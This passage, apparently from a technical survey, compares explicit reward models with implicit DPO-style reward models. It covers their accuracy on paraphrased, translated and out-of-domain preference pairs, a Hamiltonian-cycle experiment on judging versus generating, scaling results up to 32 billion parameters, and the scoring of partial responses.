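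Unlimited comparisons would include both words and correct such errors, but the two formulas generalize differently to the many wordings that limited data leaves out.

### Words that never appeared in training

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result under strong restrictions. The hidden representations stay fixed, every response in the comparisons is a single token, and both reward models can rank all the training pairs correctly. Gradient descent with small enough steps then brings both models to perfect accuracy on the training pairs. But on pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50%, however long training lasts. The explicit model eventually becomes at least as accurate on these pairs as the weights that separate the training pairs by the widest margin, and the accuracy of those weights depends on how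 well the representations capture meaning.

In the implicit model, training changes only the rows of weights for tokens that appear as responses. If "sure" and "nope" never appear, their scores stay the same, so their probabilities always change by the same factor. Both start with a reward of zero, so their rewards stay equal.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that representations are fixed. If training can also change h, the scores of unseen tokens change, and tokens whose rows resemble the row for "yes" will tend to have scores that rise and fall with its score. An implicit model could then learn to rank "sure" above "nope". The theorem also concerns new responses, not new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof, under similar conditions, that implicit reward models can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

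In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights and used responses of several words. The 80 training prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses agreed ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). After training, both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, on the training prompts and on 40 new ones. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0, but the implicit models' accuracy was 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones. These are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

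An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrases. They probably learned to penalize responses that start with "My", which opens two of the four rejected training responses and none of the preferred ones. Both paraphrases that agree also start with "My" ("My response would be certainly"). This clearly shows reliance on tokens, but the size of the effect depends on an accidental overlap in wording. Accuracy might have been closer to 50% if the paraphrases had shared no words with the training responses.

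### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and separately on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to mathematics problems from RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat responses in the test set and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases preserved the meaning. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models, with three runs each:

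| Test | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on mathematics | Implicit, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| Mathematics, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
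| Mathematics, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Programming | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The strongest evidence for reliance on tokens comes from the models trained on mathematics. Explicit and implicit models both ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject with differently written solutions, the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit models were no better than chance.

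The chat results are harder to interpret. The explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases in all 18 comparisons, but they were already ahead by 10.6 points on the original responses, and paraphrasing widened the gap only to 10.8. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test already tests new wording, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but not in exact words. If so, translation should have widened the gap, because it replaces nearly every word. Instead, the gap fell to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Perhaps small models represent the same meaning differently in different languages, which would hurt the explicit models too.

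In new domains, the implicit models often did better. After training on chat, they were 22 points ahead on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 8 points ahead on programming. After training on mathematics, they were 14 points ahead on programming. All the models trained on mathematics scored slightly below chance on chat, so neither kind had learned anything useful about it. Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit models sometimes generalize better to new domains. Each test had only 200 pairs, the same ones for every model, so differences of a few points may depend on which pairs were chosen.

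The researchers also tested two other explanations with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first was that an explicit reward uses only the representation at the end of the response, while an implicit reward depends on the representation at every token. The second was that only the implicit formula includes the reference model. Neither difference explained the results, because the pattern stayed the same when an explicit model used the average representation over all tokens and when an implicit model left out the reference model.

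Another kind of reward model reads the response, then a question about whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but the token isn't part of the response. These models correctly ranked 91.8% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs after training on mathematics, and 66.7% of the paraphrased pairs after training on chat. Both figures are much closer to the explicit models' than to the implicit models'. The implicit models' problem therefore seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general, although these models were also trained with a different loss.

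Explicit models also left a wider gap between the rewards of the two responses in a pair. On the original chat pairs, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations of the rewards, compared with 0.81 for implicit models. Larger gaps make reinforcement learning easier, because a policy learns little from responses with nearly equal rewards. They may also affect accuracy. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on several preference datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended both on the size of the gaps and on how well the training comparisons connected the kinds of responses in the test. UltraFeedback's own training data produced the most accurate model because it led to much larger gaps, even though another dataset connected those kinds of responses better.

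### Judging without being able to write

A common explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models is that they have to learn to write good responses, while explicit ones only have to recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that no efficient method can find one in every network that has one.

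The researchers generated 1,000 networks of ten points for training and 200 for testing, each with at least one such cycle, and trained reward models based on Pythia-1B to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On the test networks, the explicit model's accuracy was 0.980 and the implicit model's was 0.993. They then had the implicit model write one route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none of the routes was correct. Changing the learning rate or β led to the same result.

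An accompanying theorem explains how this is possible. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on the probability itself. To score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by a margin δ, the model never has to raise the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ is five times β, the factor is 148. A model that started out writing a correct answer once in a million attempts would need to write one no more than about once in 6,700.

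But the same calculation gives a lower limit. If every correct answer has a reward at least δ above every incorrect one, the odds of writing a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least e^(δ/β). Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01, so a margin of 0.5 would multiply the odds by at least 5 × 10²¹. A model with this margin over all possible wrong answers would almost always write correct routes, unless the starting model gave correct routes an extremely small probability. The trained model wrote none, so it may well have given high rewards to kinds of wrong answers that the test didn't include.

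The experiment is therefore good evidence that an implicit reward model can rank given pairs accurately without being able to write good answers. An implicit reward model that is right about every possible answer, by a margin that is large compared with β, must become better at writing, but an explicit one need not. This matters if a developer uses the reward model in reinforcement learning, because the policy can produce wrong answers unlike those in the comparisons.

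The result also doesn't rule out the explanation by Swamy and colleagues, who compared the quality of the text that policies write. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between writing and judging may explain why policies trained with RLHF often write better than those trained with DPO. They reject it only as the reason implicit reward models judge less accurately. They also suggest that reliance on tokens could make DPO policies worse, but their experiments don't test this.

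A DPO policy's accuracy in judging can be a poor guide to the quality of its writing. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports an experiment with human comparisons of dialogue. As the DPO policy moved further from its starting model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. With RLHF, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested. Before the decline, however, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same distance from the starting model.

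### Larger models

The six language models that Razin and colleagues used were small and had few training examples. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, compared the two kinds of reward model at sizes of up to 32 billion parameters, using 90% of a dataset of 80,000 comparisons for training. The table gives accuracy on the remaining 10% and the score on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that covers subjects such as factuality, mathematics and safety:

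| Starting model | Explicit, held-out pairs | Implicit, held-out pairs | Explicit, RewardBench 2 | Implicit, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 83.9% | 78.2% | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.5% | 79.8% | 28.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 83.0% | 47.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 93.2% | 83.4% | 72.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93.5% | 82.6% | 73.4 | 52.0 |
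| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92.6% | 84.4% | 67.3 | 52.5 |

On held-out pairs, the accuracy gap between explicit and implicit reward models grew from 5.7 points at the smallest model size to 10.9 at the largest. The largest implicit model made nearly three times as many errors as its explicit counterpart and was no more accurate than the implicit model with 8 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, the implicit models scored higher than the explicit ones at the smaller Qwen sizes but about 20 points lower at the two largest.

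This pattern would make sense if explicit reward models depend mainly on the quality of the hidden representations, which improves with size. It also suggests that the implicit models' advantage in new domains may be limited to small language models. However, most of the smallest implicit model's lead on RewardBench 2 came from one of six categories, where it scored 70.9 and the explicit model scored 16.4. Some of the gap may also come from differences in training settings. Nikulkov used a learning rate 20 times lower for the implicit models, and trained them with different software because DPO was unstable in the first program.

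*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found a similar gap on prompts that ask for a particular style. Each prompt comes with four responses, only one of which has the right style. The explicit reward model from Tulu 3, a family of open language models, ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 39.3% of the time. The implicit model from the same family scored 55.4% and 31.1%. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. This is weaker evidence about the formula, because the two models may have had different training data.

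Generalizing through hidden representations also has a drawback, because they can carry over values from pretraining that are unrelated to the comparisons, such as the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues found.

### Scoring unfinished responses

Developers still use implicit reward models, partly because these can score each step of a long solution without the developer paying anyone to label the steps. The reward is a sum over tokens, so any part of a response has its own score. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that this use doesn't match the training, which only requires the score of the whole response to fit the label.

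An ordinary explicit reward model is much worse than an implicit one at ranking incomplete responses, because its training uses only the output at the last token. When Nikulkov's 8-billion-parameter Qwen models were given only the first half of each response, they ranked 77.8% of pairs correctly with implicit rewards and 52.0% with explicit ones.

But explicit models can learn this too. Nikulkov added two terms to the training loss that push the output at each token toward the output at the next token and at the end of the response, so that it forecasts the final reward. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on half-finished responses to 74.3% and left its accuracy on whole responses unchanged. With 32 billion parameters, the modified explicit model reached 88.9% on half-finished responses, compared with 78.3% for the implicit one.
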